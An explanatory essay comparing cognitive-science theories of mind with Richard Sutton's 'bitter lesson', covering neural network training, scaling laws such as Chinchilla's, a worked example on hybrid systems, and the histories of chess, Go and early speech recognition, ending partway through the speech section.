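# Theories of the mind and the building of AI: cognitive science and the "bitter lesson"

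## What is the dispute about?

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. It took shape in the mid-1950s, alongside artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996) lists six founders, four of whom (John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon) were founding AI at the same time. The other two were the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

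The two fields have since drifted apart, and people now argue over whether AI developers can learn anything from researchers who study the mind. Chomsky and the psychologist Steven Pinker have used detailed theories of human thought and language to say what machines can and cannot do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that building such theories into machines fails in the long run and that general methods using more computation do better. Some of this disagreement is real, but some of it comes from treating several separate questions as one.

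### Theories of the mind

Before the 1950s most North American psychologists were behaviourists, who studied stimuli and responses and treated talk of anything in between as unscientific. Cognitive scientists went back to studying what happens in between. A theory of the mind, in their sense, describes the representations in which a mind holds information and the procedures that work on them. (Psychologists also use "theory of mind" for a person's ability to work out what other people think.) Miller's work on memory gives an example. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, but people get round the limit by using a procedure, recoding, to group items into representations called chunks. The digits 149217761945 are hard to remember as twelve separate digits but easy as three dates, 1492, 1776 and 1945.

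Most theories in the field treat these procedures as computation. Pinker defends that idea in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, using "computation" in a broader sense than what a laptop does. In this sense, a system computes when patterns in matter represent facts and goals, and when one pattern produces another in a way that follows logic, statistics or cause and effect. If the old patterns were accurate, the new ones will be too. That would explain how matter can be intelligent, whether in a brain or a machine.

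On the symbolic theory, the patterns are symbols and the procedures are explicit rules. *Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey, 1998) uses the standard example, addition. A child who adds 27 and 35 on paper applies rules to numerals, such as "write down the 2, carry the 1". The rules work only on the shapes and positions of the digits, yet they give the right answer. Symbolic theorists think much of thought works like this. Somebody who believes "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" has two sentence-like structures in the head, and a rule that fits any pair of that form produces "the match is off". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind has a language for such structures, the language of thought. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, links the most popular version of the computational theory to this idea. An AI program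 in this style consists largely of facts and IF–THEN rules that somebody wrote down.

Chomsky's theory is about language. English speakers accept "She hit the ball" and reject "She the hit ball", usually without being able to say why. Chomsky explains this by proposing that they have a mental grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of their language. Generative linguistics tries to describe such grammars. Chomsky holds that children have most of the system by the age of three or four, on evidence too thin to account for it, so part of it must be inborn. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) compares the inborn part to an operating system. In Mirfakhraie's interview *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (2023), Chomsky attributes language acquisition to innate structure, outside stimuli and laws of nature, in which he includes principles of efficient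 computation. He reserves the term "universal grammar" for the theory of the innate structure. Other people mostly use it, more conveniently, for the structure itself, meaning the inborn constraints on what a human language can be.

Chomsky also separates knowledge of a language from its use. Limited memory, slips and deliberate rule-breaking all affect what people say, so he treats recorded sentences as only indirect evidence of the knowledge he wants to explain. This partly explains why a machine that imitates those sentences does not impress him.

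Pinker applies the idea of an inborn faculty to the whole mind. He argues that people have separate mechanisms for reasoning about space, number, living things, tools and other minds, and a similar variety of emotions, and that natural selection shaped them because they helped our foraging ancestors to survive and reproduce. Part of the evidence comes from disorders that impair one ability but not related ones. Some people, for example, have trouble recognising faces but not other objects. Pinker likens the mechanisms to the organs of the body, which share tissues and work together. The concept of a tool, for instance, combines the concept of an object with the concept of somebody's goal. In *Organs Of Computation* (1997), Pinker sided with Chomsky against the many network modellers who hoped that a single kind of neural network, with suitable training, could do everything a mind does. Unlike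 Chomsky, however, Pinker considers evolution the key to the mind's structure.

Connectionists start from something closer to the brain's wiring. They think of the mind as networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Gureckis explains in *Parallel Distributed Processing* that, in the approach David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues published in 1986, knowledge sits in the strengths of these connections. No line in such a network reads "a tiger is a large orange and black cat". That may be an advantage, since almost every definition of an everyday concept has exceptions, such as albino tigers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* mentions another attraction, which is that a network's answers get somewhat worse when some of its units are destroyed, much as a damaged brain often still partly works, while a conventional program typically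 fails altogether when it loses some of its circuitry.

### Networks, training and language models

The artificial neural networks in today's AI come from this connectionist line, and the basic unit is very simple. It takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

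Here the *x*s are the incoming numbers, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is an adjustable constant. Suppose a unit receives 1.0 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4, and *b* is zero. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the unit passes on 0.6. When a weight is negative, activity in one unit reduces activity in the next. Engineers arrange such units in layers, and "deep learning" refers to networks with many layers. Since the units all do much the same sum, a network's abilities depend mostly on its weights.

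Training is the search for good weights. Take a network that should tell pictures of cats from other pictures. The input units receive the brightness of each pixel, and an output unit should give a high number for a cat and a low one otherwise. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. A program compares each answer with the correct label, expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*, and then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

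new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The last term measures how much the loss would change if that one weight moved a little, and *η* sets the size of the step. Engineers call this gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates that term efficiently for all the weights at once. After many rounds, the network may also get pictures right that were not in the training set, which is the goal of training.

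A language model is a network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it produces a probability for every piece that could follow. If the original text continues with "Paris", training adjusts the network's weights to make "Paris" more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the correct answers. To write, the model produces a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers make chatbots and agents by training language models further, with examples of good behaviour and with rewards. In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild describes it as one of the field's more startling discoveries that training on such a simple task, at a large enough scale, produces systems that translate, summarise and hold a conversation. One might have expected them to need grammatical rules, or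 at least somebody to correct their mistakes.

The designers still choose how the units connect, what the network has to predict and which texts it learns from, and Rothschild gives these choices much of the credit.

### Four questions

"Is cognitive science relevant to AI?" can mean any of these:

1. Did its theories help to build today's systems?
2. Will they help to build better ones?
3. Do they help anyone to forecast what AI will be able to do?
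4. Do today's systems show how people think?

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Judging past influence requires tracing who borrowed which idea from whom. The nearest thing to evidence about future usefulness is a comparison between systems with and without some mechanism that a theory recommends, and even that can mislead if the next, larger system works well without that mechanism. Forecasting skill can be judged only by checking dated predictions against what happened. Claims about how people think have to be tested in experiments on people, such as infants, patients and undergraduates.

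An idea about the brain can be very successful in engineering and still describe the brain poorly. Backpropagation trains nearly all of modern AI, in networks whose inventors had the brain in mind. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear that brains have the reverse connections this kind of learning would require, and the huge number of repetitions also looks unrealistic. A theory could also be true of people without giving engineers anything to build. Even a theory that has helped engineers may not help them again, because they may already have taken what they needed from it.

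### Birds and aeroplanes

Pinker made the most useful of these distinctions in June 2022, in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as part of *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* They were debating whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, would stop making its silly mistakes. Pinker separated two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether the way to better AI is to enlarge such models or to add other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and reasoning over propositions. AI could equal or outdo people without thinking as they do, just as an aeroplane can equal or outdo a bird while flying differently.

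Pinker had good evidence that GPT-3 is not a model of how children learn language. It was trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Children also need to interact with people. Hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned only from text. Toddlers' speech also looks quite unlike the output of a half-trained network. But this evidence does not settle how good GPT-3's successors would become as products, because customers do not care how many words a product was trained on.

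Pinker treated the two questions as related. If a model cannot do something that people do, it cannot be a good theory of how they do it, and that inference is safe. He also suggested that when a model fails where people succeed, it may lack some mechanism that people have. This is only a hint for engineers, since the missing ingredient could also be more data or a larger network. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a machine that matches people at a task may be doing it the human way or in some other way, and we can't determine which from its score alone.

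Pinker pointed out another side of the comparison with flight in 1997. Engineers who worked out lift and drag for their aeroplanes also helped to explain birds, since the same laws apply to both, even though aeroplanes have parts, such as propellers, that birds lack. Something similar could hold for learning, and Rothschild argues roughly along these lines. He grants that today's systems differ greatly from human learners and asks what would follow if they were useful models all the same. His main conclusion is that it is no longer plausible that gradual, error-driven learning is too weak to produce abilities like ours. Infants may still start with a good deal of inborn structure, since the same kind of learning could build on it.

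Chomsky makes a division much like Pinker's. He told an audience in Lisbon in 2022 that AI systems are "good engineering, but they're not good science", according to Web Summit's *‘Playing with fancy toys’*. In Polychroniou's interview *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (2023), he imagines that biologists who study how insects, birds and turtles navigate would laugh if somebody told them their problem was solved because airline pilots find their way perfectly well.

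But this distinction is hard to maintain. The 2023 essay by Chomsky and colleagues moves from the differences between chatbots and human minds to "significant limitations on what these programs can do", which sounds like a forecast about engineering. Two months later Chomsky told Polychroniou that Watumull had written the essay, and that he and Roberts had consulted on it and agreed with it. He also said that future engineering may well match or surpass what people can do, but in his account it cannot in principle match human linguistic competence, the knowledge behind the performance. Taken strictly, that is a claim about whether chatbots explain people, though readers of the newspaper essay could easily miss this. Others make the reverse inference when they take a fluent chatbot as proof that children learn language from statistics alone.

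### Two camps in one field

Cognitive science includes neural network research, though in arguments about AI the term often means only Chomsky, Pinker and the symbolic tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the field's central hypothesis, that thinking is computation over representations, broadly enough to cover connectionists. *Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes one version of the theory based on rules and symbols and another based on networks of simple units. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland were psychologists who wanted to explain human cognition. So if trained networks have beaten hand-written rules, that counts against one school of cognitive science, while another can claim some of the credit.

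The symbolic and connectionist camps disagree about what form information takes in the mind. In the symbolic theory, it takes the form of strings of symbols, and a program produces new strings step by step. In the connectionist theory, it is stored in the weights of a network's connections. Each theory therefore explains some abilities more easily than others. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". A system that builds thoughts out of reusable symbols has this ability automatically, while a network trained on one of the sentences might not manage the other. Connectionism more easily explains how people handle blurred categories and noisy input.

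Many researchers hold positions in between. Some connectionists think the brain is a network that runs a symbolic processor, roughly as a chip runs a program. Others have built hybrids, such as Paul Smolensky's method for storing symbols in a network and retrieving them. Pinker does not fit neatly into either camp. His definition of computation explicitly allows parallel and analogue machinery, and he disagreed with the network modellers largely about whether one kind of network would be enough.

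How much of the mind is inborn is a separate question. Symbolic theorists have often held that much of it is, and connectionists that little is, but neither approach requires that view. Rothschild points out that convolutional networks, which engineers use for images, are wired before training to treat every small patch of a picture in the same way. Designers can therefore build knowledge into a network's connections as well as into a list of rules, and Sutton objected to building it in either way.

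## What does the "bitter lesson" say?

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. A general method, such as search or learning, works in many domains and improves with more computation. Sutton contrasts these methods with built-in knowledge, meaning anything about a domain or about thinking that designers put into a system instead of letting the system learn it. The essay is about a thousand words long and contains no formulas or data, so readers have had to work out how strong a claim he is making.

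Sutton starts from four observations about the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers. In the long run, though, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because the researchers had wanted methods built on their own understanding to succeed.

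Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were fixed. Within one project it is roughly fixed, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. Choices that are sensible for each researcher's next paper can therefore waste years of the field's work.

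Sutton advises relying on search and learning, because they seem to keep improving however much computation they get. A chess program searches when it tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he says that in both search and learning, a system produces variations, evaluates them and keeps the ones that work, much as evolution and science do.

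He also wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", so designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents.

### The argument step by step

Sutton mixes observations, predictions and advice. Taken apart, the argument goes roughly like this:

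1. Researchers have often built their own knowledge into AI systems. (Observation)
2. This has helped in the short term. (Observation)
3. Later, such systems stopped improving, and the knowledge in them held up further progress. (Observation)
4. The breakthroughs came from search and learning with far more computation. (Observation)
5. Computation has become exponentially cheaper. (Observation)
6. The amount available will go on growing. (Prediction)
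7. General methods will therefore win in other domains too, given time. (Prediction)
8. Researchers should put their effort into search and learning. (Advice)
9. They should build in ways of discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered. (Advice)

When Sutton says that built-in knowledge held a system back, he is making a claim about causes, and observing that the system stopped improving doesn't establish it. He offers no case in which somebody ran the same system with and without that knowledge.

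The growth in computation could also slow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that Moore's law was already slowing and that only a few very large companies could still afford to train many of the networks. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, also expected a gradual slowdown but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve a millionfold over the next few decades. Joy Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, adds that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving.

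Nielsen has a better objection, to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. A prediction without a date is hard to refute, and it doesn't help anybody decide what to do for the next decade. A company that needs a working product next year has good reason to build in knowledge, since Sutton himself says this helps in the short term.

### What Sutton does not claim

Sutton's essay advises researchers to find methods that make good use of computation, since a system can have a lot of it and still use it poorly. Many readers instead took the essay to mean that scale is all you need, a slogan that *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces to a misreading, whether by Sutton or by his readers. Their interpretation is understandable, because Sutton writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He has since stated his view more directly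 in IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, where he calls computation helpful but not central to intelligence and says that real progress has to come from better learning algorithms.

Sutton still thinks design matters, because somebody has to invent the search and learning methods. Brooks objects that human ingenuity has merely moved into the structure of the network, the training procedure and the labels on millions of examples, and that Sutton fails to count it. Sutton could accept much of this, because he never claimed that his approach would save people work. The labels are a harder problem for him, because people who label pictures of stop signs to train a network are still putting in what they know. But the network learns for itself how to recognise the signs, and Sutton wants designers not to interfere with that learning.

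Sutton also doesn't say that one system should do everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialization in it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system may still do better if it works only on that task.

The essay also leaves room for cognitive science. Sutton objects to building the contents of minds into AI, presumably even if a theory described those contents correctly, because he thinks there is far too much to write down. But he wants "agents that can discover like we can", and a good theory of how people learn and make discoveries might help somebody build them.

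### How much does more computation help?

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or the computation grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the basic form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and *C* is the amount of computation (or the size of the model or the dataset). *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* becomes. The constants *a* and *α* come from fitting the formula to experiments, and *α* determines how steeply the loss falls as *C* grows.

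Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, had found curves of this kind in every domain they tested as training sets grew. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Ten months after Sutton's essay, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how regular the pattern was for language models. They trained Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, ranging in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) to 1.5 billion. For computation they found an *α* of about 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by only about a fifth. The improvement is predictable, though, and some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

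The experiments partly support Sutton on design. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters constant, varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one piece at a time, did as well as Transformers near the start of a passage but did worse later on.

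Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models, and on this point Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected them. After training more than 400 models, they fitted this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it reads in training. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited training. Computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed amount of it can increase *N* or *D* only by reducing the other. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times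 as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same schedule of step sizes for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

To test their formula, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and took the same amount of computation to train, but on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better because its designers had divided the computation better between model size and training data. Someone who read "The Bitter Lesson" as advice to build the largest possible model would have built a model like Gopher instead.

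These formulas summarize experiments, and people sometimes trust them too far. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local model because the slope can differ from one range to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger runs. The formulas also compare a learned system only with smaller versions of itself, so they alone can't show that it will overtake a different kind of system.

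Hoffmann's formula also implies that the data has to keep growing, which Sutton leaves unstated. If *D* stays fixed, the last term doesn't shrink, however large the model becomes. This is a minor problem in games, because a program can generate data by playing against itself. Elsewhere, data may arrive too slowly. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) makes this argument about problems where feedback is slow. If a method needs a million test results and each test takes a day, running them one after another would take more than 2,700 years, and a faster computer would not help. In such cases, built-in knowledge has to make up for missing experience.

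*Epistemic Compression* (2026) goes further, arguing that simple methods with domain knowledge beat raw computation whenever the world shifts after training, because scaling laws hold only for data like the training data. This is too strong as a general rule. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web pages, and larger models also did steadily better on books and Wikipedia. That is a mild shift, though, and a medical system may face a much more severe one when a new disease appears.

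### A worked example

In an invented example, a learned system gets 40% of cases wrong at first, and its error halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. In the notation above, the floor is zero and *α* is about 0.15, because 100^0.15 is about 2. A hand-built system gets 20% wrong, and extra computation doesn't improve it.

The two systems perform equally well once computation has risen a hundredfold. If computation doubles every two years, that takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years. If it quadruples every year, it takes about 3.3 years. At the slower rate, a researcher could work on the hand-built system for a good part of a career and be ahead the whole time. At the faster rate, a doctoral student who started on the hand-built system might be behind before finishing the degree.

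After that, the learned system's lead grows, as Sutton would expect. But the comparison is lopsided, because the rival cannot learn at all. Suppose instead that someone adds built-in knowledge to the learned system, and that this halves its error at every level of computation. The hybrid's error starts at 20%, then falls to 10% after a hundredfold increase in computation and to 5% after another. The purely learned system never overtakes the hybrid, and would always need a hundred times as much computation to match it.

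Sutton's conclusion follows only if the built-in knowledge does some harm later on. It might flatten the curve, so that the hybrid's error halves only with every ten-thousandfold rise. Or it might set a floor under the error. For example, 10 of the hybrid's 20 percentage points of error might come from a mistake in the built-in knowledge that training cannot correct, while the other 10 halve as before.

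| Computation, relative to the start | Learned only | Hand-built only | Hybrid, error always halved | Hybrid, flatter curve | Hybrid, 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 20% | 2.5% | 7% | 11% |

The learned system catches up with the flatter hybrid after a 10,000-fold rise, and with the hybrid that has a floor after a rise of about 1,500-fold. So the argument also needs the premise that built-in knowledge flattens the curve or sets a floor. Sutton could still be right in a weaker sense. Even the best hybrid's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.5, and at some stage building in the knowledge may no longer be worth the trouble.

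### Why would built-in knowledge hold a system back?

Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to. Some of his reasons are about researchers, who have less time for one approach when they work on the other and become attached to the one they have invested in. These reasons may well explain why a laboratory falls behind, but not why a finished hybrid would improve more slowly. A large enough field can also pursue both approaches at once. Nielsen observes that teams who build hybrids often include people who previously specialised in one of the two approaches.

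Another reason, Sutton says, is that built-in knowledge tends to make methods complicated and therefore less able to take advantage of computation. This is plausible, because today's chips are fast at large, uniform calculations and slower at irregular ones. Engineers can measure how much a particular piece of knowledge slows a method down.

Sutton's case for a floor is that the world is so complex that any account simple enough for people to write down will leave something out. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, develop this into a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. Sutton (2001) made a more practical version of the argument in *Verification, The Key to AI*, where he wrote that a system can maintain knowledge only to the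 extent that it can check that knowledge itself. If people have to find the errors, the system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. He says early chess programs ran into this problem when programmers kept adding rules that interacted in unexpected ways.

This is a good argument against a large stock of hand-written facts that only people can correct, but a much weaker one against a hybrid that can revise what its designers gave it. Suppose a system starts with the rule that birds fly, and training can weaken that rule once the system has been trained on enough examples of penguins. The rule then saves some early learning without limiting how accurate the system can become.

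Most of this debate has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations, as *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) argues. But researchers have measured the effect of building in one item on Sutton's list, symmetries. For example, if you rotate a scene, the movements of the objects in it rotate too. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but designers can build a network for which it holds automatically.

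Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared two such networks, both Transformers, on predicting how solid objects fall and collide. Throughout a thousandfold range of computation, the network with built-in symmetry had roughly half the loss of the other, and the two loss curves were about equally steep. This is very nearly the hybrid that never loses its lead. However, the researchers measured computation by counting theoretical operations, and two runs with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, partly because their code for the symmetric network ran less efficiently. Sutton warns about this drawback. The researchers also tested only one task, with at most about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of the time.

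*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a result that is worse for Sutton. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. In the network without built-in rotational symmetry, *α* was 0.142, so a hundredfold rise in computation nearly halved the error, much as in the worked example. In the others it was 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403, and the network with the richest treatment of symmetry had the highest value. At 0.403, the same rise in computation cuts the error to less than a sixth. The advantage therefore grew with scale. It also grew when they measured scale in hours on the hardware, which answers part of the worry about inefficient code. Rewarding an ordinary network for respecting the symmetry did not make its error fall faster with scale. The networks differed in other ways too,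 and each was small enough to train on a single graphics chip, so the gap may not keep widening indefinitely.

These results show that built-in knowledge doesn't always flatten the curve. They are weaker evidence about theories of the mind, because the symmetry of space under rotation is exact, as far as anyone knows, and can be written in one line. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Most of what psychologists know about how people think about objects or one another is of this kind.

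## Does the history of AI bear the bitter lesson out?

Sutton's evidence is historical. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he says, researchers first built human knowledge into their systems and then lost to rivals who used search or learning and far more computation. He gives each field a paragraph and cites no papers. The engineers who built the winning systems mostly confirm his account of which side won. But they also put a good deal of human knowledge into those systems, and he omits this or mentions it only in passing.

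### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search". The search was massive, as Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions per second, according to slides its designers presented at Hot Chips, a chip design conference.

But no chess program can follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks some number of moves ahead and then scores the positions it has reached, using a formula called an evaluation function. Deep Blue's had about 8,000 features, and Nielsen quotes the designers on one that concerned rooks. A rook is worth more on a column that no pawn blocks. If a pawn blocked the column but could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open column. The designers thought this rule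 was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

In their slides, they also called speed secondary and set the goal of including every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of chess computers. Hsu (1999) adds in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed still mattered, but that a faster design seemed too risky in the time left before the match.

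Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Kasparov never played a version without the chess knowledge, so the match can't show whether search or knowledge contributed more. It does support Sutton on a narrower point, that a program could beat the best human player by searching in a way no human does.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is better evidence. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and needed about nine hours to learn chess, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero* announcement. Scientific American reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program with a hand-written evaluation function, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest. Yet AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. DeepMind had used its computation earlier, in training,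 when some 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated practice games. AlphaZero learned from those games which moves were worth examining, and this more than made up for its slower search.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation function. But they kept a very fast search with many hand-tuned rules about which moves to skip.

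So chess went the way Sutton would expect, but it took twenty years. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced an AlphaZero-style program in 1997, when computers were far slower. If he is right, a team that wanted to beat Kasparov then was correct to build in chess knowledge.

### Go

Go was harder to program than chess. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which learned to evaluate positions instead. The researchers first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it chose the human's move 57% of the time on positions outside the training set. They then improved a copy of this network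 by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win from a position. AlphaGo's search used these networks to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 the following March.

Human games were still useful at that stage. The copy trained by playing against itself won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned from human games, but the original worked better inside the search. The designers presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-trained copy concentrated on a single best one.

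A year later the team dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero with random weights and let it play against itself. In each position its network suggests a probability *p* for every move and estimates the result, *v*. A search then looks ahead and arrives at better probabilities, *π*, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the actual result *z* is known (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and training reduces this loss:

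*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong, and the second when its suggestions differed from what the search found. A further small term discourages very large weights. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

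Silver and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one missing from the chess story. They trained a network of the same design on human games. It was ahead at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting what human experts would do. This is the crossover that Sutton describes. However, the human contribution in this case was a set of examples to imitate, and a network trained on examples has much more in common with Sutton's approach than a list of hand-written rules does.

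The ratings of the different versions help separate the causes. A 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time.

| Version | Human games | Hand-made features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |

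Master used the same learning method and network design as Zero, but it began from human games and kept the hand-made features. Master gained 1,119 points over Lee, and Zero gained another 327 over Master. Most of the improvement therefore came from better algorithms and networks. David Silver drew the same conclusion in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, saying that algorithms matter much more than data and computation.

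Training Zero still took an enormous amount of computation. The article contrasts Zero's four processors with its predecessor's 48, but those figures cover only the machines used in matches, not in training. In its first three days of training, Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would take more than 12 years, so DeepMind ran many games at once.

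AlphaGo Zero also kept some knowledge of Go. Its designers gave it the rules, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, and the fact that a position means the same after rotation or reflection. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero did not use this symmetry and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero. However, AlphaZero had trained for 13 days, while the version it beat had trained for only three. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu showed that knowledge of the game can still save computation. His program KataGo surpassed a leading copy of AlphaZero using about a fiftieth of the computation. Most of the saving came from general improvements, but some came from giving the network information about Go.

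Go is Sutton's best example, but it is unusually favourable to his argument because the rules are exact and a program can generate as many games as the available computers can run.

### Speech recognition

Sutton's third example, speech recognition, begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants, he writes, relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used newer statistical methods that did much more computation, and the statistical methods won.

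DARPA's competition, the Speech Understanding Research programme, ran from 1971 to 1976. Its target was a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and make errors on fewer than 10% of sentences. Of the main systems at the end, only Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. The others were Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and one from System Development Corporation.

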